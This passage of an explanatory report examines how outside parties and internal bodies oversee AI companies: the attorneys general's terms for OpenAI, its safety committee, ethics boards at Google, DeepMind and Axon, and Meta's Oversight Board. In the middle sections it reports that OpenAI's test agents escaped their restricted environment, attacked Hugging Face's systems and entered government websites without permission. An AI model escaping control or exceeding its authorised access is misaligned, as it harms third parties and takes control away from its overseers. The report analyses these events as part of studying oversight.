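Bonta and Jennings can also enforce the Foundation's general duties under charity law. Not For Private Gain argues that they could in principle intervene if the Foundation kept company directors who undermined the mission, or if its safety committee allowed a dangerous release for commercial reasons. Some breaches would be easy to prove, such as a missing annual report or a safety chair who joined the company's board. Proving why the committee approved a model would be far harder, because its members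 could point to ambiguous test results and say they had considered only the mission. For this reason, Not For Private Gain recommends that the attorneys general require written reasons at the time of each important decision.

The attorneys general had their greatest leverage before the recapitalisation closed. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* reports that investors had put in $26.6 billion that OpenAI might have had to repay if it didn't adopt a new structure they accepted. Delay hurt OpenAI, so Bonta and Jennings could extract concessions by withholding their approval. Now that the deal is done, they have to sue and win to force OpenAI to act. OpenAI is therefore more tempted to comply only minimally than it was in October 2025. The commitment problem remains, although there is now a signed agreement that the attorneys general can ask a court to enforce.

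### Who else could demand anything

Bonta and Jennings were not the only people pressing OpenAI, but the others had different legal rights, and some had none.

| Who | Legal basis | What they could demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorneys general | Charity law, on the public's behalf | That control and assets continue to serve the mission | About twenty conditions |
| Microsoft | Its contract with OpenAI | Terms it would accept for a new structure | Roughly 27% of the company and a revised partnership |
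| Elon Musk | His own donations and promises he said OpenAI's founders made to him | Remedies for misuse of those donations and for broken promises | Dismissed as too late |
| Former employees and civil society groups | None | They could only ask the attorneys general to act | Several of their requests appeared in the final terms |

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years. His lawsuit sought up to $150 billion and accused OpenAI's leaders of breaching a charitable trust, among other claims. According to Obsolete, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had indicated that she could block the restructuring if Musk had standing, the legal right to sue. But the trial depended on the narrower question of whether he had sued in time. The deadline was three years for a claim of breach of charitable trust and two years for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal. Musk sued in 2024, four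 years after his last contribution.

After three weeks of testimony, the jury took about two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted it on 18 May 2026 and said so much evidence supported it that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot" (Fortune, 2026). Musk announced an appeal. The court never decided whether OpenAI's leaders had misused his donations or broken their promises, so the verdict is not a judgment for or against the restructuring.

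Donors are unreliable enforcers of a charity's promise because they may notice a breach late, run out of money, or have interests of their own. Musk, for example, runs a competing AI developer and could gain from a ruling that severely weakened OpenAI. Still, the testimony in his case gave campaigners evidence that no attorney general had published.

The open letters worked differently, because the groups that sent them could not force OpenAI to respond. In April 2025 Not For Private Gain told both attorneys general that removing nonprofit control would violate the duty owed to the charity's beneficiaries. Another coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta the same month. The consumer group Public Citizen went further in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, arguing that OpenAI had been functioning as a for-profit corporation since at least November 2023.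 OpenAI evidently took the April petition to Bonta seriously, because it wrote to him in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) to rebut what it called "serious misconceptions".

The letters may also have changed the outcome. After the May reversal, Not For Private Gain warned that nominal control would not be enough, because directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation have no primary duty to the mission unless the company's charter gives them one. The final charter gives them that duty for safety and security decisions, but not for the rest of the business. We can't know whether Bonta and Jennings would have insisted on this anyway, but the campaigners at least gave their offices a detailed legal argument.

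### A rescue or a retreat

Supporters compare the result with OpenAI's plan of December 2024. Senator Chris Coons of Delaware welcomed an agreement that kept a nonprofit in control while letting the company compete (*Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI*, 2025). Even Not For Private Gain said the outcome substantially improved on the first proposal. Todor Markov, another former employee, told Obsolete that it was better than he had expected. He thought the Foundation directors' duty to the mission partly made up for the overlapping boards, because it gave the attorneys general a continuing way to intervene.

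Critics point out that until 2025 the nonprofit managed the whole business and the mission came before profit in every decision, whereas the mission now has priority only in decisions about safety and security. The right to govern artificial general intelligence is also no longer reserved for the nonprofit, and Microsoft's licence no longer excludes it. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. Later testimony that the safety committee had formally delayed two models counts against the strongest form of this claim, that the nonprofit never did so.

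Both comparisons are accurate, but they measure different things. The attorneys general stopped OpenAI from removing the nonprofit's control, which is good evidence that an outside enforcer can make an oversight body harder to undo. They also let OpenAI weaken the nonprofit in exchange for new promises. A company determined to weaken its oversight body might therefore ask for more than it needs, expecting to concede some of it. There is no proof that OpenAI planned this, but Obsolete argues that the final terms largely gave the company what it originally wanted.

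Not For Private Gain warns that the Foundation's new wealth could bias the safety committee towards speed. Every $100 billion added to OpenAI's value adds about $26 billion to the Foundation's stake, and the warrant pays out only after enormous growth. The money is for charity, so directors do not gain personally as shareholders do, but a director who believes the money could cure diseases might still find a six-month delay painful. Ellen Aprill, who thinks the settlement offers stronger protection than the earlier proposals, told Stokel-Walker that with so many shared directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

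The attorneys general have political incentives of their own. Both are elected, and OpenAI brings California jobs and tax revenue. The memorandum mentions these benefits repeatedly, and its first term commits OpenAI to keeping its headquarters in the state. Obsolete cites reporting that OpenAI executives had privately raised the possibility of leaving California, although Altman said publicly that he had told Bonta the company would not threaten to do so. Bonta listed the commitment to stay among his achievements in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). If he badly wants OpenAI to stay, he has less leverage in a dispute with it.

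Staffing may also limit enforcement. The Foundation reimburses outside experts' fees only for transactions that require 21 days' notice, not for routine supervision of model releases. A future attorney general might have less interest in AI than Bonta, or fewer lawyers to spare. The memorandum would remain in force, but nobody could make the attorney general use it.

### The first year

In July 2026 OpenAI added David Vélez and Robin Vince, who run financial companies, to both of its boards. Not For Private Gain (2026) noted that their companies are significant OpenAI customers, which may create conflicts of interest. The memorandum requires most of the company's directors to be independent, but lets the company's own board decide who qualifies. *OpenAI Report Card* also points to OpenAI's $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, made about two months after the memorandum, when Altman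 and the director Adam D'Angelo had personal stakes in it.

Paul Christiano, the former Anthropic trustee, joined the Foundation's board and its safety committee on 9 September. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. His appointment, about six weeks before the deadline, gave the Foundation a second director who does not sit on the company's board. California's text calls for "at least one current" Foundation director to serve only on the Foundation's board, which could mean that an existing director should have left the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, though harshly critical, accepts that appointing a newcomer met the requirement.

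Christiano has expertise that Anthropic's trustees mostly lack, and he has not softened his opinions. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that neither OpenAI nor the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He said his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and asked outsiders to judge the company by behaviour they could verify. Like Bernanke at Anthropic, he could draw attention to a dispute by resigning, but the other directors can easily outvote him.

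OpenAI was also reportedly preparing to list on the stock market in 2027 or sooner. The memorandum's terms all continue after the company goes public, and the Foundation must approve most new kinds of voting shares. OpenAI could still use a listing to propose new terms, as Anthropic's founders did before Anthropic's listing. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's Class N rights and the safety committee's contract would remain in force after a listing.

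The most serious enforcement so far followed an accident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their restricted environment and attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bonta opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In November he sued the Foundation and the company.

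The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and ignored signs that its agents had escaped. It also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on the allegations. The complaint quotes a warning about "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" that appears word for word in the statement by Christiano, a director of the Foundation, which the state is suing.

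The lawsuit is evidence against the suspicion that Bonta would be too friendly to a large local employer. It is weaker evidence for the value of nonprofit control, because he brought it under California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not under charity law or the memorandum. He could have used the same laws against a developer not controlled by a charity. Those laws also allow civil penalties, which the memorandum does not provide.

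Bonta also alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. In the memorandum, OpenAI had agreed to hold regular meetings and provide "timely information about its operations". If the allegation is true, the attorney general did not get what he needed from those meetings, even though he had a signed agreement and the power to sue.

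## What the operating record shows: company safety committees and ethics boards

The terms Bonta and Jennings obtained give OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee the power to halt a release, but its members still have to recognize a dangerous model and be willing to stop it. The committee had been operating for more than a year when OpenAI signed those terms. Its record and those of similar bodies elsewhere show how oversight works in ordinary years, without an attempt to dismiss a chief executive.

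### OpenAI's committee since 2024

OpenAI's board created the committee in May 2024, the same month that Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, two leaders of its safety research, left. Leike publicly accused the company of neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products". The committee could only make recommendations, Fortune (2024) reported. Sam Altman sat on it with the directors Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, so he was helping to review his own decisions.

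The committee spent its first 90 days examining OpenAI's safety procedures. In September, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the committee would become independent of management. Altman and Taylor left the committee. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run US Cyber Command, joined D'Angelo and Seligman. The committee and the full board could now delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

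OpenAI's board could have abolished the committee as easily as it had created it, but instead strengthened it within four months. Kolter told O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, that the agreements with the attorneys general largely confirmed powers the committee already had. If so, the agreements mainly made those powers harder to take away.

### How a release reaches the committee

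Suppose OpenAI's staff find that a new model can break into well-protected computer systems. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, they take the results to the Safety Advisory Group, whose members are employees appointed by OpenAI's leaders. The group assesses the risk and recommends safeguards. Altman, or someone he designates, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release, as Stokel-Walker explains. The committee can review that decision and intervene.

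The framework therefore lets a release go ahead unless the committee acts. If every model needed the committee's signature, members with doubts could withhold it until the company persuaded them. Under the framework, they have to raise their doubts in time and be confident enough to overrule the chief executive. The unpublished contract that California required may have changed this.

The committee also relies on the people it checks for much of its information. According to OpenAI, the company's leaders brief the committee on safety tests before major releases, and it meets regularly with the safety and security teams. A few part-time directors can't repeat a laboratory's tests themselves. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode and a frequent critic of OpenAI, told O'Brien he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff.

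Two disputes in 2026 concerned employees the committee depends on. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding it and said that the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI that improves itself all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI preparedness team* that OpenAI did not dispute the new division of work. That division may bring risk assessment closer to the engineers who know each subject, but it may also make it harder for the committee to find someone outside senior management who understands a model's risks as a whole.

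In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who wrote to the committee and the Safety Advisory Group the following week. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they warned that colleagues had become afraid to raise concerns or work openly with outside experts. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an outside evaluation organisation, during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the three had broken rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers say they acted within the company's norms at the time.

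An outsider can't settle that dispute, but the committee could lose information whoever is right. If researchers aren't sure which conversations could get them fired, the safest choice is to have fewer of them. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI answered the letter with an internal memo and a public statement.

### Known delays

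Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential. The later testimony that it had formally delayed two models is the clearest public evidence that it has used its power. But a three-day delay to finish a test would be much weaker evidence of the committee's strength than a three-month delay that Altman opposed.

OpenAI also held back models in 2026 without publicly crediting the committee. It slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety tests after finding that the model might reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity in its framework (Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026)). On 28 September it announced it would delay the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) attributes the decision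 to concerns raised by the company's researchers. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" because it had become more persistent at finishing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

Heath (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, that OpenAI had paused work on its most advanced models and moved resources to safety. The company paused training again in September, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without permission.

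These expensive decisions count against the view that a company will always choose speed. But they are weak evidence that the committee can restrain Altman, because he was publicly calling for the industry to slow down at the time. A harder test would be a model that he wanted to release and the committee wanted to stop.

The committee may have asked for some of these delays, or managers may have proposed them first because the committee existed. If Kolter persuaded Jain in private to run another month of tests, the public would see only a later release date. A failed committee is much more likely to become news, because its members resign or its staff talk to reporters.

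A rough calculation shows how little a quiet record proves. Suppose a strong committee has a 10% chance each year of a public dispute with management, because it settles most objections privately, and a powerless one has a 2% chance, because it rarely objects. Someone who thinks the two equally likely, and then sees two years without a dispute, should put the probability that the committee is strong at

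0.9² ÷ (0.9² + 0.98²) ≈ 46%

Two quiet years have barely changed the initial estimate of 50%. Paul Christiano advises judging developers by behaviour that outsiders can verify, but that advice is therefore hard to apply to the committee he has joined. The committee could make this easier by publishing how many models it reviewed and how many it delayed, without revealing anything about the models themselves.

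### The board OpenAI shared with Microsoft

Before the committee existed, OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint deployment safety board, which was supposed to review powerful models before either company released them. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India without the safety board's approval. Tasha McCauley later said this was one of the incidents that contributed to the directors' distrust of Altman.

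In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the New York Times more details about the test. He said the board had also done nothing to stop a wider release after reports that Bing was behaving strangely. A Microsoft spokesman first denied that the Indian test had used GPT-4. He later acknowledged that Bing had mixed in results from an early version of the model, and said the board had not reviewed the test beforehand but had approved it afterward.

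This was a simple case of neglect. Microsoft could start the test without the board's approval, so nobody had to abolish the board or change its rules. Approval after the fact is a poor substitute because users had already used the model. Microsoft suffered no visible penalty at the time, and its partnership with OpenAI continued.

Although the board couldn't enforce its decisions, it was still useful because it left a record that a director could check against the chief executive's account. According to the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, Helen Toner asked for the documents behind Altman's claim that the board had approved three changes to GPT-4, and found approval for only one.

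### Google's council and DeepMind's ethics board

Google announced an outside council on AI ethics on 26 March 2019. Its eight members were to meet four times that year and advise the company on difficult uses of AI, but they had no power to block anything. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her statements about transgender people and immigrants. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google abolished the council on 4 April, before it had met.

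Google could abolish the council easily because it did not have to break a contract or win a shareholder vote. The decision brought embarrassing publicity, but keeping the council might have caused more trouble with Google's staff. Employees can support an oversight body, but here they helped to end one because they objected to who was on it.

The council was meant to help Google apply the AI principles it had published in 2018. In February 2025 Google dropped the pledge in those principles not to pursue AI for weapons. The council could not have prevented this, but a public objection from eight outside experts would have made the change more awkward.

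DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in January 2014, had sought stronger oversight. Its founders made an ethics board a condition of the sale. The Economist's magazine 1843 reported in 2019 that a legal agreement gave the board control over any artificial general intelligence DeepMind might build. Google never published a list of the board's members. Parmy Olson's book *Supremacy* describes a single meeting, held in 2015 at the offices of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company.

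The founders then spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure that would limit Google's control of their technology. Google ended the talks in April 2021, according to the Wall Street Journal. It planned instead for a board made up mostly of its own senior executives to oversee DeepMind's work, a role meant for the promised board, which neglect had weakened.

By 2021 DeepMind's founders had little to bargain with. They had already sold the company, so they could no longer refuse to sign, and their research depended on Google's money and computers. Their main remaining threat was to leave. The attorneys general who reviewed OpenAI's restructuring lost leverage in a similar way when it closed, but they could still go to court.

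It is hard to identify anything Google lost directly by refusing. The original board's weakness may have hurt Google indirectly, because Musk has said he helped found OpenAI partly out of fear of Google's control over DeepMind. If so, the lack of a credible restraint helped create one of Google's most serious competitors. This was a serious harm, but it came too late and too unpredictably to protect the board.

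DeepMind also had a panel of nine public figures who reviewed its health care work and published two annual reports. In November 2018 Google announced that it was moving the health team into a new division, and the panel ended. The reorganisation removed the unit the panel was reviewing, so Google could lose the reviewers without a dispute.

### Axon's ethics board

Axon makes Taser stun guns and body cameras for the police. In 2018 it set up a board of outside experts on AI, policing and civil liberties to advise it. In 2019 the board recommended against putting face recognition on Axon's cameras, and the company agreed. An advisory body can therefore change a product, at least when management is open to persuasion. Axon's own doubts about the technology's accuracy made the advice easier to accept.

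In 2022 the board voted eight to four against a small trial that would have let police use drones armed with Tasers. On 2 June, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a much more ambitious plan to place such drones in schools. Board members had urged the company not to announce it.

Because Axon had ignored the board, nine of its 12 members resigned within days, Smith paused the project, and the company lost a good deal of credibility. Outsiders understood the dispute immediately because the members could point to a particular plan and a recorded vote. OpenAI's directors gave the public no comparable explanation when they dismissed Altman.

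But members who resign over one decision are no longer there to object to the next. Axon went on to recruit a new advisory council, without the people who had shown that they would leave over a bad decision. In December 2025 the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, were testing Axon cameras with face recognition, the use that the old board had advised against six years earlier. A new board might have approved the trial, since Axon called it research and the technology had improved since 2019, but Axon could decide with or without a board's approval.

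| Body | Members | Power | What happened | What it cost the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, 2024 | At first directors including Altman; later only directors from outside management | Advice at first, then power to delay or halt a release | Restaffed and strengthened; reportedly delayed two models | Any revenue lost through delays |
| OpenAI and Microsoft's deployment safety board | Representatives of both companies | Review before release | Neglected during the test in India | Little at first; later, some of the directors' trust |
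| Google's ethics council, 2019 | Eight outsiders | Advice | Abolished after nine days | Bad publicity |
| DeepMind's ethics board, 2014 | Not disclosed | Reportedly control over artificial general intelligence | Neglected, then replaced by a board of mostly Google executives | Nothing obvious; perhaps a new competitor |
| Axon's ethics board, 2018 | Outside experts, 12 by 2022 | Advice | Ignored, then restaffed after nine resignations | A paused product and lost credibility |

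No company needed permission from anyone outside its own management to neglect or abolish its oversight body. The relocation critique describes these bodies well. Axon suffered the largest and most immediate loss among these cases, caused by nine people who acted together because the company's rules let management overrule them.

### Committees at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Since Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory in 2023, Google DeepMind has described two internal councils. One, led by its chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, and its head of responsibility, Helen King, reviews projects against Google's AI principles. The other, led by co-founder Shane Legg, deals with the risks of artificial general intelligence. Legg has worried publicly about those risks for many years, and insiders like him may have more influence than outsiders who visit four times a year.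 But they are employees, and the company could dissolve either council without asking anyone else.

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, published in 2025, leaves decisions about the riskiest models to senior managers, not to its Oversight Board. A 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission requires Meta to keep a privacy committee of independent directors. The company has no equivalent obligation to keep a committee for dangerous AI.

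xAI, the developer of the Grok models and now part of SpaceX, published a risk framework in August 2025 that assigns particular risks to individual employees. It described no independent committee with power over releases. An earlier change at xAI shows how quietly a company can drop a restraint. Musk founded it as a public benefit corporation, and CNBC reported in August 2025 that it had given up that status by May 2024. The change went largely unnoticed for more than a year, even though Musk was suing OpenAI over its own change of structure.

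Quiet endings like this leave a second gap in the evidence. Google's council and Axon's board are well known because they collapsed in public, but an internal committee that stops meeting may never appear on a list of failures. We therefore can't estimate from the known cases what proportion of committees fail.

### The safety teams due by 31 December 2026

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an AI safety accord with President Trump (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The companies promised internal controls, independent audits and board oversight. Duball's headline, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes these promises as morally binding, but no law requires the companies to keep them.

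The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the six companies, with SpaceX now in place of xAI, agreed to form internal teams to monitor model safety and to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that they must also announce a timetable for technical safety controls by that date and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. By then they "aim" to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review their compliance.

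A joint deadline helps with one part of the commitment problem. Anthropic justified dropping its promise to pause by saying that competitors would carry on, and a duty shared by all six companies puts none of them at a disadvantage to the others. However, forming a team and hiring an auditor cost little compared with delaying a model, so companies have little reason to break these promises. The published commitments neither give the teams power to stop a release nor protect their members from dismissal by the managers whose models they monitor.

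The companies also have a lot of room to decide what counts as compliance. Signatories have not yet fully defined the "key areas" that the new controls must cover, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by Semafor. Stan notes that no date is set for the auditors to finish their work. OpenAI and Google already employ many safety researchers and could probably meet the first deadline by giving some of them new titles.

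The board committees may be more useful than the teams, because directors can question a chief executive without risking their jobs the way employees do. At Meta and SpaceX, though, Mark Zuckerberg and Musk control most of the votes that elect directors, so if a committee found either company in breach, the man it was reporting on could replace its members at the next election.

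## Protected money and limited powers: Meta's Oversight Board

Mark Zuckerberg's votes decide who sits on Meta's board of directors, but not who sits on the company's Oversight Board. In July, the Oversight Board had 20 members (Oversight Board, 2026), about half the number envisaged in its original charter. Meta pays for their work through a trust and cannot take back the money it has put in. Google's ethics council and Axon's advisory board had no such protection. But the Oversight Board reviews what people post on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and has no say over whether Meta releases an AI model.

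### The company, the trust and the board

Meta, then called Facebook, set up the trust in October 2019 to limit how much its money could influence the board's decisions. The trust owns a separate company, Oversight Board LLC, which employs the board and its staff. Up to six trustees manage this company and approve the board's yearly budget. The board's members choose which cases to hear and decide them.

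The Oversight Board's trust, like Anthropic's, is a purpose trust under Delaware law. Under the latest version of the trust deed (Oversight Board, 2025), Meta cannot revoke the trust. If the trustees decide that its purpose can no longer be fulfilled, they and Meta together choose organisations that protect free expression to receive the remaining money. Meta therefore can't recover any money by closing the board.

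Meta kept much more control over the trustees. It appoints them and picks their chair, whose vote breaks ties. A trustee's first term lasts two years and later terms last three. Meta can tell trustees to resign without giving a reason during the last six months of any term and the first twelve months of a renewed one, so a trustee on a renewed term can be dismissed this way for 18 of its 36 months. An amendment in December 2025 appears to have lengthened the period at the start of a renewed term from six months to twelve. Meta and the trustees must both agree to amend the deed, so the trustees seem to have accepted a weaker position. They earn at least $200,000 a year, which gives them some reason to want reappointment.

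Board members are one step further from Meta. The company chose the first co-chairs and helped them choose the first members, but a committee of the board has since selected candidates for the trustees to appoint. Under the version of the charter published by the Oversight Board (2023), members serve three-year terms, up to a maximum of three terms, and the trustees oversee renewals. During a public consultation on the charter, people objected that the company might dismiss members it disliked. Facebook (2019) confirmed in response that only the trustees could remove members, and that they could do so for breaking a code of conduct but not for their decisions about content.

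That rule only covers removal before a term ends. The trustees, whom Meta chooses, could still decline to renew the members who criticize it most. There is no public sign that this has happened.

| Decision | Who must agree |
|---|---|
| Take back money already in the trust | Nobody has this power |
| Add money | Meta or another American donor, but neither has to |
| Appoint a trustee | Meta |
| Remove a trustee at any time | A majority of the trustees, or Meta alone after a formal accusation of serious misconduct |
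| Remove a board member before a term ends | The trustees, but not over content decisions |
| Amend the charter | A majority of the trustees, a majority of the board and Meta |
| Set up another company, or move the money to a similar trust | The trustees and Meta |

The charter's amendment rule protects the board well against one way Meta could undo it, which is rewriting the board's powers without its members' consent. But the same rule lets Meta veto any expansion of those powers.

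### Protected money and optional money

Meta first contributed $130 million. In *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board* (2019), Facebook said it expected the money to last at least two full terms, or about six years. In 2022 the Oversight Board announced another $150 million. A Reuters report by Rooprai and Singh gives the two most recent commitments.

| Announced | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
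| 2019 | $130 million | About six years |
| 2022 | $150 million | "Ongoing" support, with no end date |
| 2024 | At least $30 million a year | Three years |
| May 2026 | $13 million | Through 2028 |

These figures can't simply be added up, because the 2024 commitment may partly describe the spending of money that the trust already held.

The trust protects money only after Meta has paid it in. The deed requires Meta to make further payments only for the managers' insurance, and only if the trust can't afford the premiums. The trustees may recommend additional funding, but Meta may refuse it "in its sole and absolute discretion".

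Meta used that discretion in 2026. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that the company had significantly reduced the board's funding, planned more cuts in 2027 and 2028, and had told members it might stop funding the board after that. Board staff, who had been through layoffs in 2024, expected another round. Platformer's sources also said Meta was referring fewer cases and policy questions to the board while looking for savings to help pay for AI infrastructure. The 2024 promise of at least $30 million a year should still have applied. Meta may have been paying well above that minimum before the cuts, but a promise of future money is still much weaker than money already in the trust.

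In May, co-chair Paolo Carozza announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that Meta would fund the board through 2028 and had renewed its promises to refer difficult cases and respond publicly to recommendations. At $30 million a year, Meta's new $13 million payment would last about five months, so the board must either have savings or expect a much smaller budget. *Meta gives Oversight Board $13 million to keep it afloat through 2028* (2026), a news item citing Platformer, noted that the payment didn't necessarily change Meta's plans after 2028.

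A larger gift at the start would have protected the board permanently. If the trust earned 4% a year above inflation, an endowment of

$30 million ÷ 0.04 = $750 million

could support it indefinitely. That is about a day and a half of Meta's revenue in 2025. By paying in instalments, Meta kept an easy way out that requires no vote, no lawsuit and no broken contract. It only has to wait for the money to run out.

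Meta can't punish an unwelcome ruling by immediately withdrawing the board's money, which gives the board some protection. But members who want the board to survive beyond 2028 know that it depends on Meta for funding. This dependence hasn't visibly softened their public criticism of Meta, some of which was very harsh in 2025 and 2026.

### Binding rulings and optional advice

The board can order Meta to remove or restore a post, and Meta has promised to obey. In one 2026 case listed on the Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* page, the board made Meta remove an AI-generated video that bullied a young Muslim woman. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's policies, either alongside a ruling or in a longer advisory opinion requested by Meta. Meta has to answer these recommendations publicly but doesn't have to follow them.

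Even the binding rulings depend on Meta's word. In the trust deed, Meta states only that it and its platforms "intend to follow" them. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, says that the board exists "at the whim of its creator" and that its rulings technically bind no one. The first claim is slightly too strong, since Meta can't dissolve the trust on a whim, but the second is fair. According to the board's five-year review, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, Meta has in practice kept its promises to follow rulings and answer recommendations.

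Users send the board millions of requests, according to *Meta isn't setting its Oversight Board free just yet* (Engadget, April 2026), but its case numbers for 2026 had reached only 47 by June. A few dozen rulings can't do much directly for billions of users, so the board's wider influence depends on its advice.

Meta and the board both publish a success rate for the board's recommendations, but the two rates measure different things. Turner's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (2026) counts 326 recommendations that Meta had answered by the end of 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* says the company has committed to implementing 80% of them or exploring whether it can. The Oversight Board's *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content* puts the share that Meta has implemented at 75%.

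| | The board's count | Meta's count |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | More than 300 | 326 |
| Share counted as successes | 75% | 80% |
| What counts as a success | Meta has implemented it in full or in part | Meta has agreed to implement it or is exploring whether it can |
| The rest | Refused, or not yet implemented | Refused, or closed for another reason |

Applied to 326 recommendations, the board's rate gives about 245 successes and Meta's gives about 261. Meta's total includes recommendations it may never adopt, and the board complains that a few have been under "feasibility assessment" for more than two years. Not all of the roughly 65 recommendations outside Meta's 80% are refusals, because Meta has a separate category for work it says it already does. Neither rate separates full from partial implementation.

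Both rates also count a small change of wording the same as a major change of policy. Repetition can affect them too, because a board that repeats its advice can add to the total without asking for anything new. For example, a Meta appendix tracks similar recommendations from three different cases as one piece of work.

### Policies that changed

Individual policies are better evidence of the board's influence than the percentages. Meta used to remove posts that applied the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", to people it classed as dangerous. The word led to more removals than any other. In 2024 the board advised Meta to stop automatically treating the word as praise for violence, and Meta adopted most of the advice. The board's data team then found that, among posts with over 50,000 views, the daily number containing the word had risen by 19.5%.

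The board also persuaded Meta to allow an Iranian protest slogan that can mean either "death to" or "down with" the country's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Instagram posts containing the slogan rose by 29% across the same set of accounts. Another recommendation led Meta to let people explain the context of a post when they appeal against its removal. In February 2024 Meta received more than 7 million appeals about posts removed for hateful conduct, and 80% of the users who appealed added an explanation.

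The board reported these results in a review of its own success, and protests in Iran could have increased use of the slogan regardless of Meta's rules. Even so, the changes affected many more people than the original cases did. Tech Policy Press' *What AI Companies Can Learn From the Oversight Board* argues that published decisions set precedents and are open to criticism from outsiders. Someone who disagrees with the board about "shaheed" can read its reasons and Meta's reply, whereas nobody outside OpenAI can read why its safety committee delayed a model.

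But none of these changes threatened much of Meta's revenue. Allowing more political speech and explaining decisions more clearly may even please users. The examples show that Meta will take good advice when little revenue is at stake, which is useful but doesn't require a commitment device.

### Three disputes

Facebook suspended Donald Trump indefinitely on 7 January 2021, the day after his supporters stormed the US Capitol, and then asked the board whether that was right. In May the board upheld the suspension but objected that Facebook's rules didn't allow indefinite ones. It returned the decision Facebook had tried to hand off, giving the company six months to choose a penalty from its rules. A month later the company set the suspension at two years and published new penalties for public figures. It let Trump back in early 2023.

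The board acted independently in this case, although Fortune (2021) noted that its money ultimately came from Facebook. However, Facebook declined to answer seven of the board's 46 questions, including some about whether the design of its service had helped to spread Trump's posts. The charter lets the board request information it reasonably needs, but the board could not make Facebook provide it.

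The second dispute was over a subject Meta decided it didn't want the board to consider. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Meta temporarily allowed some calls for violence against the invading soldiers. It asked the board for an advisory opinion on how to moderate posts about the war, then withdrew the request in May, citing safety and security concerns. The concerns were plausible because a Russian court had just banned Facebook and Instagram as extremist. The board said it was disappointed, but it couldn't issue the opinion without the request.

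However, Meta could not entirely prevent the board from considering the war, because users can appeal too. In November 2022 the board ruled in favour of a user in Latvia who had compared Russian soldiers to Nazis and quoted a Soviet poem about killing fascists. It is harder for a company to keep cases from an oversight body if people outside the company can bring them. But the appeal produced a ruling on one post, not the broad review of wartime policy that Meta had first requested.

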